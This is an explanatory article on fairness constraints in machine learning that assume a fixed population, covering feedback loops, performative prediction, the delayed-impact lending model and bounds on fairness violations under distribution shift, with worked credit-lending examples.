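# Present-normative interventions in machine learning: fairness constraints and the population changes they ignore

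## What a present-normative intervention is and what it assumes

A present-normative intervention requires a machine learning system to meet a norm, such as equal loan approval rates for two groups, and assumes that the population will stay as it is today. Banks, employers and courts use machine learning to predict people's outcomes, and these systems have often treated some groups worse than others. Engineers usually correct this by defining a measure of unfairness, computing it on the data they have, and ruling out any model that scores too high. But a lender's decisions affect who can repay a loan next year, who applies, and whose repayments the lender sees. A model that met the norm on last year's data may therefore miss it on this year's, or may keep meeting it while the underlying inequality persists or grows.

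Raab's doctoral dissertation in computer science, *Machine Learning and the Multiagent Alignment Problem* (2024), introduced the term. Other researchers use different words for much the same thing. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses "static fairness", and *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) contrasts analyses of a snapshot of reality with analyses of a process that unfolds over time.

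### Training on a fixed distribution

A lender has records of past loans. Each record holds an applicant's features $x$ (income, debts, a credit score), the outcome $y$ (repaid or not) and the applicant's group $g$. The lender wants a rule $h_\theta$ that turns features into a decision, where $\theta$ denotes the rule's adjustable numbers. In the simplest case, $\theta$ is a single credit-score cut-off, and the rule is a threshold policy that accepts everyone above the cut-off.

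A loss function $\ell$ puts a price on each mistake. Averaged over the population, it gives the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$L(\theta, D) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\,[\,\ell(h_\theta, z)\,]$$

The distribution $D$ describes how often each combination of features, outcome and group occurs. Nobody observes $D$ directly, so the lender treats its own records as a sample from $D$ and averages over them.

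Suppose a default costs a lender 700 and a repaid loan earns it 100. Accepting someone who will repay with probability $p$ brings in $100p - 700(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.875. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, call this cut-off the break-even point. It depends only on the two amounts, not on how many people in each group have scores that high, so a lender that cares only about its own loss can end up with very different acceptance rates for two groups.

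To prevent that, the lender adds a fairness constraint. Raab writes the general problem as

$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta, D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(\theta, D) \le \varepsilon$$

where $V$ measures the violation of the norm and $\varepsilon$ is the amount the lender will tolerate. Raab's standard choice for $V$ is the variance, across groups, of some rate $\xi_g$. With two groups this is just the square of half the gap between them: acceptance rates of 56% and 25% give $V = 0.155^2$, or about 0.024. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero demands exact equality.

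### Three group criteria

Most research on fairness constraints requires one of three rates to be equal across groups, and a small example shows how they differ. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. The share who would repay, called the group's qualification rate, is 60% in A and 30% in B. With no constraint, the lender accepts 48 of the 60 qualified applicants and 8 of the 40 unqualified ones in A, and 18 of the 30 qualified applicants and 7 of the 70 unqualified ones in B.

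*Demographic parity* asks for the same acceptance rate in every group:

$$\xi_g = \Pr(\hat{y} = 1 \mid G = g)$$

The lender accepts 56% of group A and 25% of group B, so it violates the fairness constraint. It could comply by accepting any 40 people from each group.

*Equal opportunity* asks for the same acceptance rate among qualified people:

$$\xi_g = \Pr(\hat{y} = 1 \mid Y = 1, G = g)$$

The rates are 80% in A (48 of 60) and 60% in B (18 of 30). Six more loans to qualified people in B would raise its rate to 80% (24 of 30), the same as A's.

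*Equalized odds* adds the same demand for unqualified people:

$$\xi_{g,y} = \Pr(\hat{y} = 1 \mid Y = y, G = g) \quad \text{for both } y = 1 \text{ and } y = 0$$

The lender accepts 20% of A's unqualified applicants and 10% of B's. In addition to the six extra good loans, it must now either make seven more bad loans in B or cut its bad loans in A from eight to four.

The criteria conflict. If the lender takes the first of those two routes, it accepts 56 people from A and 38 from B, which violates demographic parity. When qualification rates differ, no rule that does better than chance satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds. Equal opportunity and equalized odds also require the lender to know who would have repaid, including among people it turned away. Raab notes that equal opportunity may not always be measurable in practice because such labels are missing.

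### The tacit assumption

The same $D$ appears in the loss and in the constraint, and Raab's definition depends on it. Present-normative interventions "prescribe a norm or standard that is specific to a present context", represented by $D$, and the people who use them tacitly assume that $D$ is fixed. An intervention meets this definition because of how it uses a norm, whether or not the norm is a good one. For example, demographic parity is present-normative when a lender imposes it on this year's applicants without considering next year's.

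An earlier version of the idea appeared in 2021, when Raab and Liu's *Unintended Selection* used "normative present fairness" for fairness definitions that ignore how a population responds to a new prediction policy. For instance, loan applicants may seek higher wages, falsify their income or stop applying when banks change their rules. The 2024 term is broader because it covers any $V$, including one that nobody has written down as a formula. For example, engineers can collect examples of a system's behaviour, have people label each one acceptable or unacceptable, train a second model to reproduce the labels, and use its average output as $V$. Raab describes this as a leading proposal for regulating the outputs of large language models, whose possible misbehaviour is too varied for a simple statistic to capture. However, research on how populations respond has overwhelmingly dealt with classifiers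 that accept or reject people, so its results apply to language models only by analogy.

Distributions rarely stay fixed, and much of the change has nothing to do with the lender. Raab mentions interest rates, economic growth, employment and migration as other causes. He also reproduces an experiment with classifiers that predict income, each trained on data from one of five US states. On data from 2018, the classifiers were less accurate and violated demographic parity more, because the economy had changed independently of them.

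A constraint can fail even when the population does not shift. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) proves that demographic parity on predicted outcomes does not guarantee demographic parity on true outcomes. In its test on real income data, prediction error alone left roughly a third of the original disparity in place under a constraint that seemed, at decision time, to have removed all of it.

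Induced dynamics are changes in the population or its data that the system's own decisions cause. Unlike outside shifts, these changes depend on the policy, so data gathered under one lending rule are a poor guide to how another rule would perform.

### How decisions change the data

In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 24 papers and sorted feedback loops into five types by the part of the decision process that the decision alters. Lending can involve all five at once.

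| Feedback loop | What the decision changes | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | A person's real qualification | A loan pays for training that raises the borrower's earnings |
| Feature | The measurements the lender sees | Repayment raises the credit score, and default lowers it |
| Sampling | Who applies | Members of a group with few approvals stop applying |
| Model | Which outcomes enter the training data | The lender observes repayment only among people it accepted |
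| Outcome | The result being predicted | A high interest rate makes default more likely |

Real qualification and measured features are easy to confuse. Someone who opens several credit lines to lift a credit score changes the measurement without becoming better able to repay, which makes the score less informative. Someone who gets a better job changes both the score and their ability to repay, which makes them a good borrower. The two may look identical in the lender's data.

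Feedback can make things better or worse. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform that began by underestimating one group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. As the platform recorded those users' clicks, the error shrank towards zero. In another of their simulations, users who received no recommendation left, and each newcomer's chance of belonging to a group matched that group's share of the users already present. The group with less initial interest fell from 504 of 1,000 users to 89 after 10,000 steps.

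The modeller usually assumes which routes of influence are open. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2020) proposed drawing these assumptions as causal diagrams, with an arrow for each influence, so that others can dispute them one at a time. The paper redrew a well-known lending model in which an applicant's score does not change after a refusal, and remarked that this assumption may be inaccurate, since going without a loan can cause financial problems.

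Modellers also simplify by letting one part of $D$ change while holding the rest fixed. Raab distinguishes three cases. Under *label shift*, the share of qualified people in a group changes, but the distribution of features among qualified people stays the same. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of features changes, but people with a given set of features are still as likely to repay. In the third case, only participation changes, so groups make up larger or smaller shares of applicants but their members are otherwise the same.

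### Two ways to model the response

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, made the distribution a function of the model. If the lender deploys $\theta$, the data that come back follow a distribution $D(\theta)$. Their motivating case is a bank that estimates a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate because of it, and so raises the risk further. The quantity the bank would like to minimise is the performative risk,

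$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\,\ell(Z; \theta)\,]$$

in which $\theta$ does two jobs: it makes the predictions and it shapes the people they are about. The bank generally does not know the map $D(\cdot)$, so it cannot minimise this directly. It can, though, refit the model to whatever data arrived last, deploy the result and go round again:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,[\,\ell(Z; \theta)\,]$$

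This is repeated retraining. At no step does the bank predict how the data will respond.

Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which a model predicts that an event, say a default, has probability $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, where the feature $X$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The true probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + k\theta X$, where $k$ is the strength of the feedback. Let $\mu = 0.2$ and $k = 0.1$. Before any model exists, people with $X = +1$ default 70% of the time, so the bank fits $\theta = 0.2$. Deploying that model raises their default rate to 72%. The next fit gives 0.22, the one after it 0.222, and the fits converge to $\mu/(1-k)$, about 0.2222. There, the predictions match the outcomes they bring about, and retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*.

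Under their squared-error loss, performative risk is lowest at $\mu/(1-2k) = 0.25$, not at the stable value. At 0.25 the bank predicts a 75% default rate where 72.5% occurs, so each forecast is slightly off. But the default rates of the two kinds of customer are further apart than at the stable value, which makes outcomes easier to predict and lowers the average squared error (0.2000 against 0.2006). A bank that fully anticipated its own influence would have a small incentive to widen the difference between its customers, because performative risk accounts for how they respond to predictions but not for whether that response is desirable.

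Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges when the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved enough to have one clear minimum) and small changes in the model cause only limited changes in the data. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows more generally that, for any map $D(\cdot)$, an online learning method converges to stability if its average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. This guarantee concerns loss and does not cover $V$. Researchers have also extended the framework to incomplete data, such as outcomes that the decision-maker records only selectively (*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, 2026).

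The map $D(\cdot)$ has no memory. Deploying the same model in two different years must produce the same distribution, whatever happened in between. The alternative, which Raab sets out alongside it, gives the population a state $s$ that carries over from round to round:

$$s_t = U(\theta_t, s_{t-1}), \qquad D_t = M(s_t)$$

The state could be each group's qualification rate. The function $U$ maps the current policy and the previous state to the next state, and $M$ turns the state into a distribution of applicants. In this model, the same approval rule can have different effects on a group that starts at 30% qualified and a group that starts at 60%.

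Whether a model has memory affects how it can explain inequality. In a model without memory, two groups that respond in the same way and face the same rule must end up alike, so a lasting gap has to come from an assumed difference in how the groups respond. With memory, unequal starting points can be enough to produce one. Raab and Liu used a model with memory, in which people imitate successful peers, because they did not want to assume that groups are inherently different. The distinction hardly arises for a single round, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) translates the 2018 lending model of Lydia Liu and colleagues, which Creager and colleagues redrew, into a performative prediction problem.

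A lender that retrains under a fairness constraint solves the constrained problem afresh each round, on the latest data:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \; L(\theta, D_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(\theta, D_t) \le \varepsilon$$

The model is then applied to $D_{t+1}$, so the constraint is always one round behind. If the population eventually stops changing, the lag disappears and the norm holds for the people the model is applied to, but this doesn't tell us what state the population has settled in.

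### Three ways to fail

Once the population has responded to the lender's constraint, the intervention can fail in three ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The constraint may no longer hold. It may still hold while the underlying gap persists. Or it may hold and backfire, leaving the group it was meant to help worse off, or the gap wider, than without the constraint.

The constraint $V(\theta, D) \le \varepsilon$ applies to one distribution, $D$. Without a further assumption linking a new distribution $D'$ to $D$, the violation on $D'$ could be anything. Even an improvement in people's ability to repay can break the constraint. Suppose a lender satisfies equal opportunity by accepting 48 of 60 qualified people in group A and 24 of 30 in group B. Ten of the people it rejected in B then become able to repay, with no change in their scores. The lender's rule now accepts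 24 of 40 qualified people in B, or 60%, against 80% in A. This change does not affect demographic parity, but a change in who applies can. If the lender accepts 40 of 100 applicants in each group and 20 of those it rejected in B do not apply again, repeating the same decisions gives B an acceptance rate of 50%, against 40% in A, even though no more people in B receive loans.

*Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) generalizes the argument. It holds everything about the population fixed, including how each person would fare with and without a loan, and lets only the decisions change. A predictor that satisfies demographic parity in training then still satisfies it in use, because the criterion doesn't depend on outcomes. Equalized odds can fail, because it depends on outcomes, which loans change. In the paper's simulation, a loan multiplies an applicant's odds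 of becoming a homeowner by ten, and a predictor of home ownership initially satisfies equalized odds. Lenders then approve more of the poorer group's applicants whom the predictor marks as likely owners. As the approval rate for these applicants rises, by up to about 32 percentage points, the poorer group's error rates fall and the difference in error rates between the groups grows.

Mishler and Dalmasso deliberately used a useless predictor in that simulation (it depends on a random number unrelated to income) and set the change in approvals by hand, so the simulation shows that a lapse can happen but not how often it does. They propose defining the criterion by what would happen without the loan, which the lender's decisions cannot change as long as the people themselves stay the same. Raab derives limits on how badly a constraint can lapse, but someone still has to supply a limit on how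 far the distribution can move.

Logic alone cannot settle questions of persistence and backfire. Demographic parity can hold in every round, with 40 acceptances from each group and $V$ at zero, while A's qualification rate stays at 60% and B's at 30%. Raab and Liu define long-term fairness as eventual equality between groups in the underlying variables that cause the disparities, such as qualification. They observe that present norms need not lead to this equality and may work against it. Gohar and colleagues also list definitions of long-term fairness that compare the total rewards two groups collect over time, or the chance that a rejected person could qualify with limited effort. A policy can do well on one of these definitions and badly on another.

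Whether a constraint has backfired depends on what would have happened without it. If group B's qualification rate falls from 30% to 20% under demographic parity, the constraint has backfired only if the rate would have stayed above 20% without it. A before-and-after record of the constrained system cannot show whether that is true.

Which of these outcomes occurs depends on how people respond. When the lender makes 40 loans in group B, where 30 people are qualified, at least ten go to borrowers who will default. If default damages a borrower's score and refusal does not change it, those ten are worse off for having been accepted. This is the mechanism behind the delayed-impact result of Liu and colleagues. If access to credit raises earnings for most of the 40, or if refusal itself does harm, the same rule can leave the group better off, with the same $V$, $\varepsilon$ and initial $D$.

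The population's response to a fairer policy can even benefit both the lender and applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues note that researchers still commonly judge the trade-off between a lender's loss and fairness on a historical, static dataset. They instead compared policies on the population that each one produces, using a form of fairness that improves the position of the worse-off group and never lowers anyone's acceptance rate. Accepting disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point can leave them in a state that leads to a lower loss for the lender than rejecting them would. When it does, policies that put little weight on fairness are worse for the lender than a fairer one, and no better for applicants. However, a lower loss for the lender doesn't prove that applicants are better off, because Valdrighi and colleagues found that a loss measured in classification errors can fall when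 applicants become less qualified.

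## Theory: what one round of decisions does to the people decided on

The simplest models of induced dynamics follow a population through a single round of decisions. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) modeled a lender whose loans change borrowers' credit scores, to find out whether fairness constraints help the group they are meant to protect. In their model, demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise that group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, and they sometimes lower it where an unconstrained lender would have raised it.

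### How a loan changes a score

Each applicant has a score $x$ and repays with probability $\rho(x)$, which rises with the score. A borrower who repays gains points and one who defaults loses them. Someone the lender refuses keeps the same score. With a gain of 75 points and a loss of 150, the values Liu and colleagues later used in their simulation, the expected change from a loan is

$$\Delta(x) = 75\,\rho(x) - 150\,(1-\rho(x))$$

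A borrower gains from a loan on average only if their chance of repaying is above two thirds. If a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, the lender makes money only on people whose chance of repaying is above 80%. Applicants between two thirds and 80% would therefore gain on average, but a lender that only seeks profit rejects them. A fairness constraint can do good by making the lender accept them.

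Liu and colleagues assume that any loan a lender expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score. They reason that a lender can lose the whole sum it lent but earn only the interest. Under this assumption, an unconstrained lender never lowers a group's average score. The assumption would fail for a lender that lost no more on a default than it earned on a repaid loan. That lender would accept anyone with a better than even chance of repaying, including many people whose expected scores would fall.

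### The outcome curve

The change in a group's mean score adds up the expected changes of everyone the lender accepts:

$$\Delta\mu_g = \sum_x \pi_g(x)\,\tau_g(x)\,\Delta(x)$$

Here $\pi_g(x)$ is the share of group $g$ with score $x$, and $\tau_g(x)$ is the chance that the lender accepts someone in the group with that score. Under a threshold policy, the group's acceptance rate determines $\tau_g$, so one can plot $\Delta\mu_g$ against that rate. Liu and colleagues call this plot the outcome curve. It starts at zero, where nobody gets a loan. As the lender lowers its cut-off, each new borrower is less likely to repay than the one before, so the curve climbs more and more slowly, peaks where $\Delta(x)$ reaches zero, and then falls.

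A policy causes *improvement* if the group's mean score rises and *active harm* if it falls. It causes *relative harm* if the mean ends up lower than it would have under the unconstrained, profit-maximising policy. A policy can therefore cause both improvement and relative harm. Relative harm matches backfire because it compares outcomes with and without the constraint. If the lender is the more cautious party, any constraint that causes active harm also causes relative harm.

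### A worked example

The table divides the members of groups A and B from the previous section, with qualification rates of 60% and 30%, into five levels of creditworthiness. The lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. Each row's last column gives the change in B's mean score if the lender accepts everyone in B down to and including that row.

| Chance of repaying | People per 100 in A | People per 100 in B | Expected score change per loan | Lender's expected gain per loan | Change in B's mean score |
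|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 10 | +52.5 | +0.5 | +5.25 |
| 70% | 20 | 10 | +7.5 | −0.5 | +6.00 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | −37.5 | −1.5 | +2.25 |
| 30% | 10 | 10 | −82.5 | −2.5 | −6.00 |
| 10% | 20 | 60 | −127.5 | −3.5 | −82.50 |

With no constraint, the lender accepts only the top row, which is 40% of A and 10% of B, and B's mean score rises by 5.25 points. As B's acceptance rate increases, this gain peaks at a rate of 20%, falls back to 5.25 points at 22%, and turns negative at about 33%. A constraint that moves B's acceptance rate to between 10% and 22% therefore helps B. A rate between 22% and 33% causes relative harm, and a rate above 33% causes active harm.

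Where a constraint puts B on this curve depends on B's share of applicants. Under demographic parity, the lender chooses the most profitable acceptance rate that applies to both groups. Suppose B makes up 10% of 1,000 applicants and the lender is considering raising the rate from 30% to 40%. It would make 90 more loans in A, for a gain of 45, and 10 more in B, for a loss of 25, so it would raise the rate. If B made up 20% of applicants, the same increase would gain 40 in A and lose 50 in B, so the lender would stay at 30%.

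Equal opportunity instead requires equal acceptance rates among people who would repay. Of every 100 people in A, 60 would repay, and the unconstrained lender accepts 36 of them (60%). Of every 100 in B, 30 would repay, and it accepts 9 of them (30%). To reach 60% in B, it must accept 18 people who would repay, which takes 24 loans. It has no reason to go further, since every additional loan in either group would lose money.

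| B's share of applicants | Loans per 100 in B, demographic parity | Change in B's mean score | Loans per 100 in B, equal opportunity | Change in B's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | +6.00 | 20 | +6.00 |
| 20% | 30 | +2.25 | 24 | +4.50 |
| 10% | 40 | −6.00 | 24 | +4.50 |

Both constraints help B when it is a large minority. When B is a small minority, equal opportunity causes slight relative harm and demographic parity causes active harm. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if lending to B at A's unconstrained rate would lower B's mean score, demographic parity causes active harm whenever B is a small enough share of the population. So the smallest minorities are most at risk of being lent too much, because the lender loses little on bad loans to them compared with what it would lose by giving up good loans in A.

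The outcome curve for B does not show the harm to A in the favourable row of the table, where B is 40% of applicants. The lender satisfies demographic parity there partly by cutting loans to A from 40 per 100 people to 20. B's mean score ends up 0.75 points higher than with no constraint, and A's 10.5 points lower.

Equal opportunity can also harm a group by giving it too few loans. Suppose that of every 100 people in B, 30 have a 90% chance of repaying and 70 have a 10% chance, while in A, 40 have a 90% chance and 60 have a 70% chance. The unconstrained lender accepts 30% of B and 40% of A, but its loans reach 79% of the people in B who would repay and only 46% of those in A. Unless B makes up about three quarters of applicants, the cheapest way for the lender to equalise these shares is to cut B's loans from 30 to about 17 per 100 people, which shrinks the rise in B's mean score from 15.75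 points to about 9. Demographic parity never reduces lending to a group that the unconstrained lender accepts at a lower rate.

Neither criterion is safer in general. Liu and colleagues found settings in which demographic parity harms a group and equal opportunity helps it, and settings in which the reverse is true. But they also identified a set of conditions that favours equal opportunity: B's scores have the same distribution as A's but shifted downwards, repayment rises linearly with the score, and lending to everyone in B with an above-average score for the group would raise B's mean score. Under these conditions, equal opportunity causes improvement whenever demographic parity does, and sometimes when demographic parity causes active harm.

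Underestimating a group strengthens the case for a constraint. Suppose B is 20% of applicants and the lender underestimates everyone in it by one row of the table, treating people with a 90% chance of repaying as if they had a 70% chance, and so on down. With no constraint, it lends to nobody in B, and the group's mean score doesn't change. Under demographic parity, it settles on an acceptance rate of 20%, which happens to be the peak of B's true outcome curve. Liu and colleagues show that underestimating a group always lowers its acceptance rate under both the unconstrained policy and demographic parity, so a constraint has more room to help before it starts to harm. Suspecting that scores are biased against a group is therefore a reason to worry less about over-lending to it.

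If the lender knew the outcome curve, it would not need either criterion. Liu and colleagues propose maximising the worse-off group's mean score directly, subject to a cap on lost profit. In the example, the lender would accept 20% of B and keep its decisions for A unchanged, at a cost of 5 for every 100 people in B. This method needs a good estimate of $\Delta(x)$, which lenders may not have. Like the two fairness criteria, it also generally needs a separate cut-off for each group, which the law may not allow.

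### The credit-score simulation

To see where real populations fall on the curve, Liu and colleagues used a sample of 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850. They compared white and Black borrowers, and set their shares of the population at 82% and 18%. Someone who fell at least 90 days behind on any debt in the following 18 to 24 months counted as a defaulter. They took each group's score distribution and its repayment rate at each score from the data, and chose the other numbers themselves. They assumed that a borrower's score rises 75 points after repaying and drops 150 after defaulting, and that a lender loses either 4 or 10 times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan.

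At a ratio of 4, demographic parity lowered Black borrowers' mean score, which counts as active harm. Equal opportunity and the unconstrained policy had similar effects on that score, and neither caused active harm. At a ratio of 10, the lender needs a 91% chance of repayment to break even, so it is stricter with everyone. Neither constraint caused active harm at this ratio. Liu and colleagues remark that constraints may do more good here, because an unconstrained lender refuses many people who would benefit from a loan.

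The simulation shows that lending decisions can fall in the harmful part of the curve under realistic score distributions. It is weaker evidence about what demographic parity would do in practice, because nobody observed how scores changed after loans made under it. The result depends on the ratio of loss to profit, and presumably also on the assumption that a default moves a score twice as far as a repayment.

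Sun, Cuesta-Infante and Veeramachaneni (2022), in *The Backfire Effects of Fairness Constraints*, varied that assumption. If repaying adds $X_+$ points and defaulting takes away $X_-$, a loan raises the borrower's expected score only when the chance of repaying is above

$$q = \frac{X_-}{X_+ + X_-}$$

Sun and colleagues applied each policy repeatedly in three settings: harsh (gains of 75 and losses of 150, so $q$ is two thirds, as above), neutral (75 and 75, so $q$ is one half) and forgiving (150 and 75, so $q$ is one third). As $q$ rose, demographic parity came to produce the largest difference between the groups' average changes in repayment probability. This fits the outcome curve, whose peak moves to a lower acceptance rate as $q$ rises. However, their lender breaks even at a 50% chance of repayment, so in the harsh setting even the unconstrained policy accepts people whose scores fall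 on average.

Sun and colleagues also found that the choice of summary statistic can reverse the ranking of policies. In the forgiving setting, demographic parity produced the smallest difference between the two groups' changes in mean repayment probability (0.005, against 0.011 with no constraint) but the largest difference between their changes in median repayment probability (0.039, against 0.007). Under every policy, people who started with good chances of repaying pulled away from the rest of their group.

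They define backfire as a difference between the groups' changes that is at least as large as the difference at the start. Taken literally, this means every policy backfires, because at the start neither group has changed and the difference is zero. The measure also treats a group that catches up the same as one that falls behind. The constraint they call equalized opportunity requires equal acceptance rates among people who would *default*, so their results for it do not carry over to equal opportunity. Their comparisons between policies are still informative, but they do not establish how often a constraint does worse than no constraint.

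### What one round leaves out

Liu and colleagues assume that refusal does no harm. They acknowledge that a refused application can lower a credit score, but consider the effect small next to that of a default. Their results still hold if refusal lowers scores modestly, provided that the unconstrained policy still doesn't lower the group's mean score. A large drop can overturn them. In the worked example with B at 10% of applicants, suppose that each refusal lowers the applicant's score by 50 points. B's mean score then falls by about 40 points with no constraint and by 36 under demographic parity, so demographic parity, which caused active harm before, is now the better policy. This reversal occurs once a refusal lowers a score by more than 37.5 points.

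The outcome curve also measures only a group's mean score. In the example, demographic parity at a rate of 40% lowers B's mean by 6 points, but 24 of the 40 borrowers repay and their scores rise. The curve also leaves out what they bought with the money.

This model's most important omission is retraining, since the lender sets its cut-offs only once. Even if the lender refitted its own model to the new scores, it might not correct the over-lending. When B is 10% of applicants, the lender moves from 30% to 40% because it gains 45 in A and loses 25 in B. If defaults then lowered all the extra borrowers in B to a 10% chance of repaying, the loss would rise to 35. The lender would still make the same choice if A had not changed, because the gain there would be larger.

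Retraining can also work in a group's favour, but a model of one round cannot predict whether it will. According to *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020), constraints that a lender applies repeatedly can promote equality between groups or disrupt equality that would have arisen without them. Liu and colleagues defend modelling a single round by arguing that designers usually know when they will next evaluate and redesign a system, and that over longer periods the wider economy may matter more than the lender's choices. Their model is therefore best suited to predicting the first effect of a new policy.

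### Bounding the lapse without predicting the response

All of these results depend on knowing how scores respond to loans. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, avoid that requirement by asking only how badly a fairness constraint can be violated when the population changes by a limited amount. The worst case is the new distribution $D'$, within a fixed distance of the old distribution $D$, on which the lender's existing rule is most unfair. If the population stays within that distance, the violation can't be worse than in this case.

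Finding the adversary's best choice is often hard, but a limit on how fast the violation can grow is enough. Let $b_g$ be the furthest that group $g$ can move. Suppose that each unit of movement in the group adds at most $m_g$ to the worst-case violation, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition. Then

$$V(\theta, D') \le V(\theta, D) + \sum_g m_g\, b_g$$

Here $V$ is the absolute gap between two groups' rates, summed over every pair if there are more than two groups.

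The bound becomes concrete for demographic parity when only qualification rates move (label shift). A group's acceptance rate is an average of two rates: the rate among its qualified members, $\beta_g^+$, and the rate among its unqualified members, $\beta_g^-$. If the qualification rate changes by one point, the acceptance rate changes by $\beta_g^+ - \beta_g^-$ points. For two groups, this gives

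$$V(\theta, D') \le V(\theta, D) + \sum_g b_g\,\left|\beta_g^+ - \beta_g^-\right|$$

and with more groups the sum is multiplied by the number of groups minus one.

Suppose a lender satisfies demographic parity by accepting 40 of 100 people in each group. In A it accepts 36 of the 60 who are qualified and 4 of the 40 who are not, and in B it accepts 24 of 30 and 16 of 70. The acceptance rate is therefore 50 points higher for qualified people than for unqualified people in A, and about 57 points higher in B. If these acceptance rates stay fixed and neither group's qualification rate moves by more than 10 points, the gap between the groups' overall acceptance rates can grow to at most 5.0 + 5.7 = 10.7 points. It reaches that bound if A's qualification rate rises to 70% and B's falls to 20%. If both rise by 10 points, the gap is less than one point. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern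 in a simulated population in which people copy successful strategies. The bound was close to the true change when the groups' acceptance rates moved in opposite directions, and much too high when they moved together.

An accurate classifier has a large difference between $\beta_g^+$ and $\beta_g^-$, so changes in qualification rates disturb its demographic parity more. A lender that accepted people by lottery would have no difference, so no change in qualification could disturb its equal acceptance rates. Equal opportunity and equalized odds continue to hold under label shift, because a fixed rule accepts the same share of qualified people however many there are. This no longer holds if the newly qualified people have different features from those who were qualified before.

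Under covariate shift, applicants' features change but repayment at given features does not. The bound for demographic parity then depends on how uneven the shift is, which Chen and colleagues measure using the ratio of new to old frequency for each kind of applicant. If this ratio has a standard deviation of 0.2 in a group with a 40% acceptance rate, the group can add up to about 10 percentage points to the gap. This limit is largest for acceptance rates near 50%.

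They tested the bounds on about 1.6 million US Census survey records from all 50 states between 2014 and 2018. Their classifiers predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the groups were women and men. In one test, they trained a classifier on a state's 2014 data and applied it to the same state's 2018 data. The change between those years was close to label shift, and the bound for demographic parity was higher than the real change in the violation but of the same order of magnitude. In the other test, they applied a classifier trained in one state to a different state. Covariate shift was the better approximation in this case, and the bound for demographic parity was useful for only some of the cut-offs they tried.

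The classifiers were hypothetical, so their decisions did not cause any of these shifts. The test shows that the bounds can be informative for real populations, but a lender would still have to know in advance how much its decisions could change the population. The bounds also don't measure whether anyone is better off.

### When the fairer policy is better for both sides

A fairer policy can also benefit both the lender and applicants, as the previous section mentioned. To work out when it does, Valdrighi and colleagues give the lender a fairness weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and let it choose the cut-offs that minimise

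$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{lender's loss} + \lambda\times\text{unfairness}$$

on today's data. Each value of $\lambda$ gives a policy that is Pareto-optimal, which means that no other policy does better on one count without doing worse on the other. On today's data, then, more fairness always costs the lender something or leaves its loss unchanged. Valdrighi and colleagues then compare the policies again, each on the population it has created. One policy *dominates* another if it is now at least as good on both counts and strictly better on one.

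A fairer policy can dominate under the previous section's condition: accepting worse-off applicants at the break-even point must leave them, on average, in a state that costs the lender less than the state refusal would leave them in. If this holds and unfairness is measured by the refusal rate of the group that fares worse, then every fairness weight below some positive level is dominated by a higher one.

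The condition is easy to meet when refusals cost the lender nothing. Suppose a default costs 5 and a repaid loan earns 1, so that the break-even point is a repayment probability of 5/6, or 83%. A first loan to someone at that point brings in nothing on average. If the borrower repays, and this raises their chance of repaying again to 90%, a second loan is worth 0.4 to the lender. If they default, the lender refuses them next time and loses nothing more. The first loan therefore creates an expected future gain of about 0.33. In general the gain is

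$$c\,(\alpha^+ - \bar{c})$$

where $c$ is the cost of a default, $\bar{c}$ is the break-even probability and $\alpha^+$ is the borrower's chance of repaying after one success. It is positive whenever repaying a loan makes someone a better risk.

This resembles an ordinary investment, but the comparison leaves out what the lender loses on the first round of loans, because each policy's loss is measured only on the population it has created. That first-round loss is close to zero for applicants right at the break-even point but larger for those well below it, so a lender that counted both rounds could prefer the less fair policy.

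The result above also depends on the definition of fairness. It assumes *Rawlsian* fairness, which minimises the loss of whichever group is worse off and so never lowers either group's acceptance rate. *Egalitarian* fairness minimises the difference in loss between the groups, which is demographic parity if the loss is the refusal rate. A lender can reduce that difference by refusing more people in the better-off group, as it did to A in the worked example. Under egalitarian fairness, a fairer policy dominates only if the lender's gain on the worse-off group outweighs its loss on the better-off one and the worse-off group does not overtake the other.

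Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 500,000 applicants from the same 2003 credit-score data, of whom 88% were white and 12% Black. A default lowered a score by 150 points and a refusal lowered it by 50. They tried three values for the gain from repaying, under Rawlsian fairness:

| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weights that a fairer policy dominates | Cut-off for Black applicants at the lowest undominated weight |
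|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | Below about 0.09 | About 620 |
| 75 | Below about 0.19 | About 580 |
| 150 | Below about 0.27 | About 550 |

With no weight on fairness, the cut-off score for Black applicants was about 655. The cut-off for white applicants did not change at these weights. So the more a repaid loan helped the borrower, the more a lender stood to gain, after the population had responded, from accepting Black applicants with lower scores.

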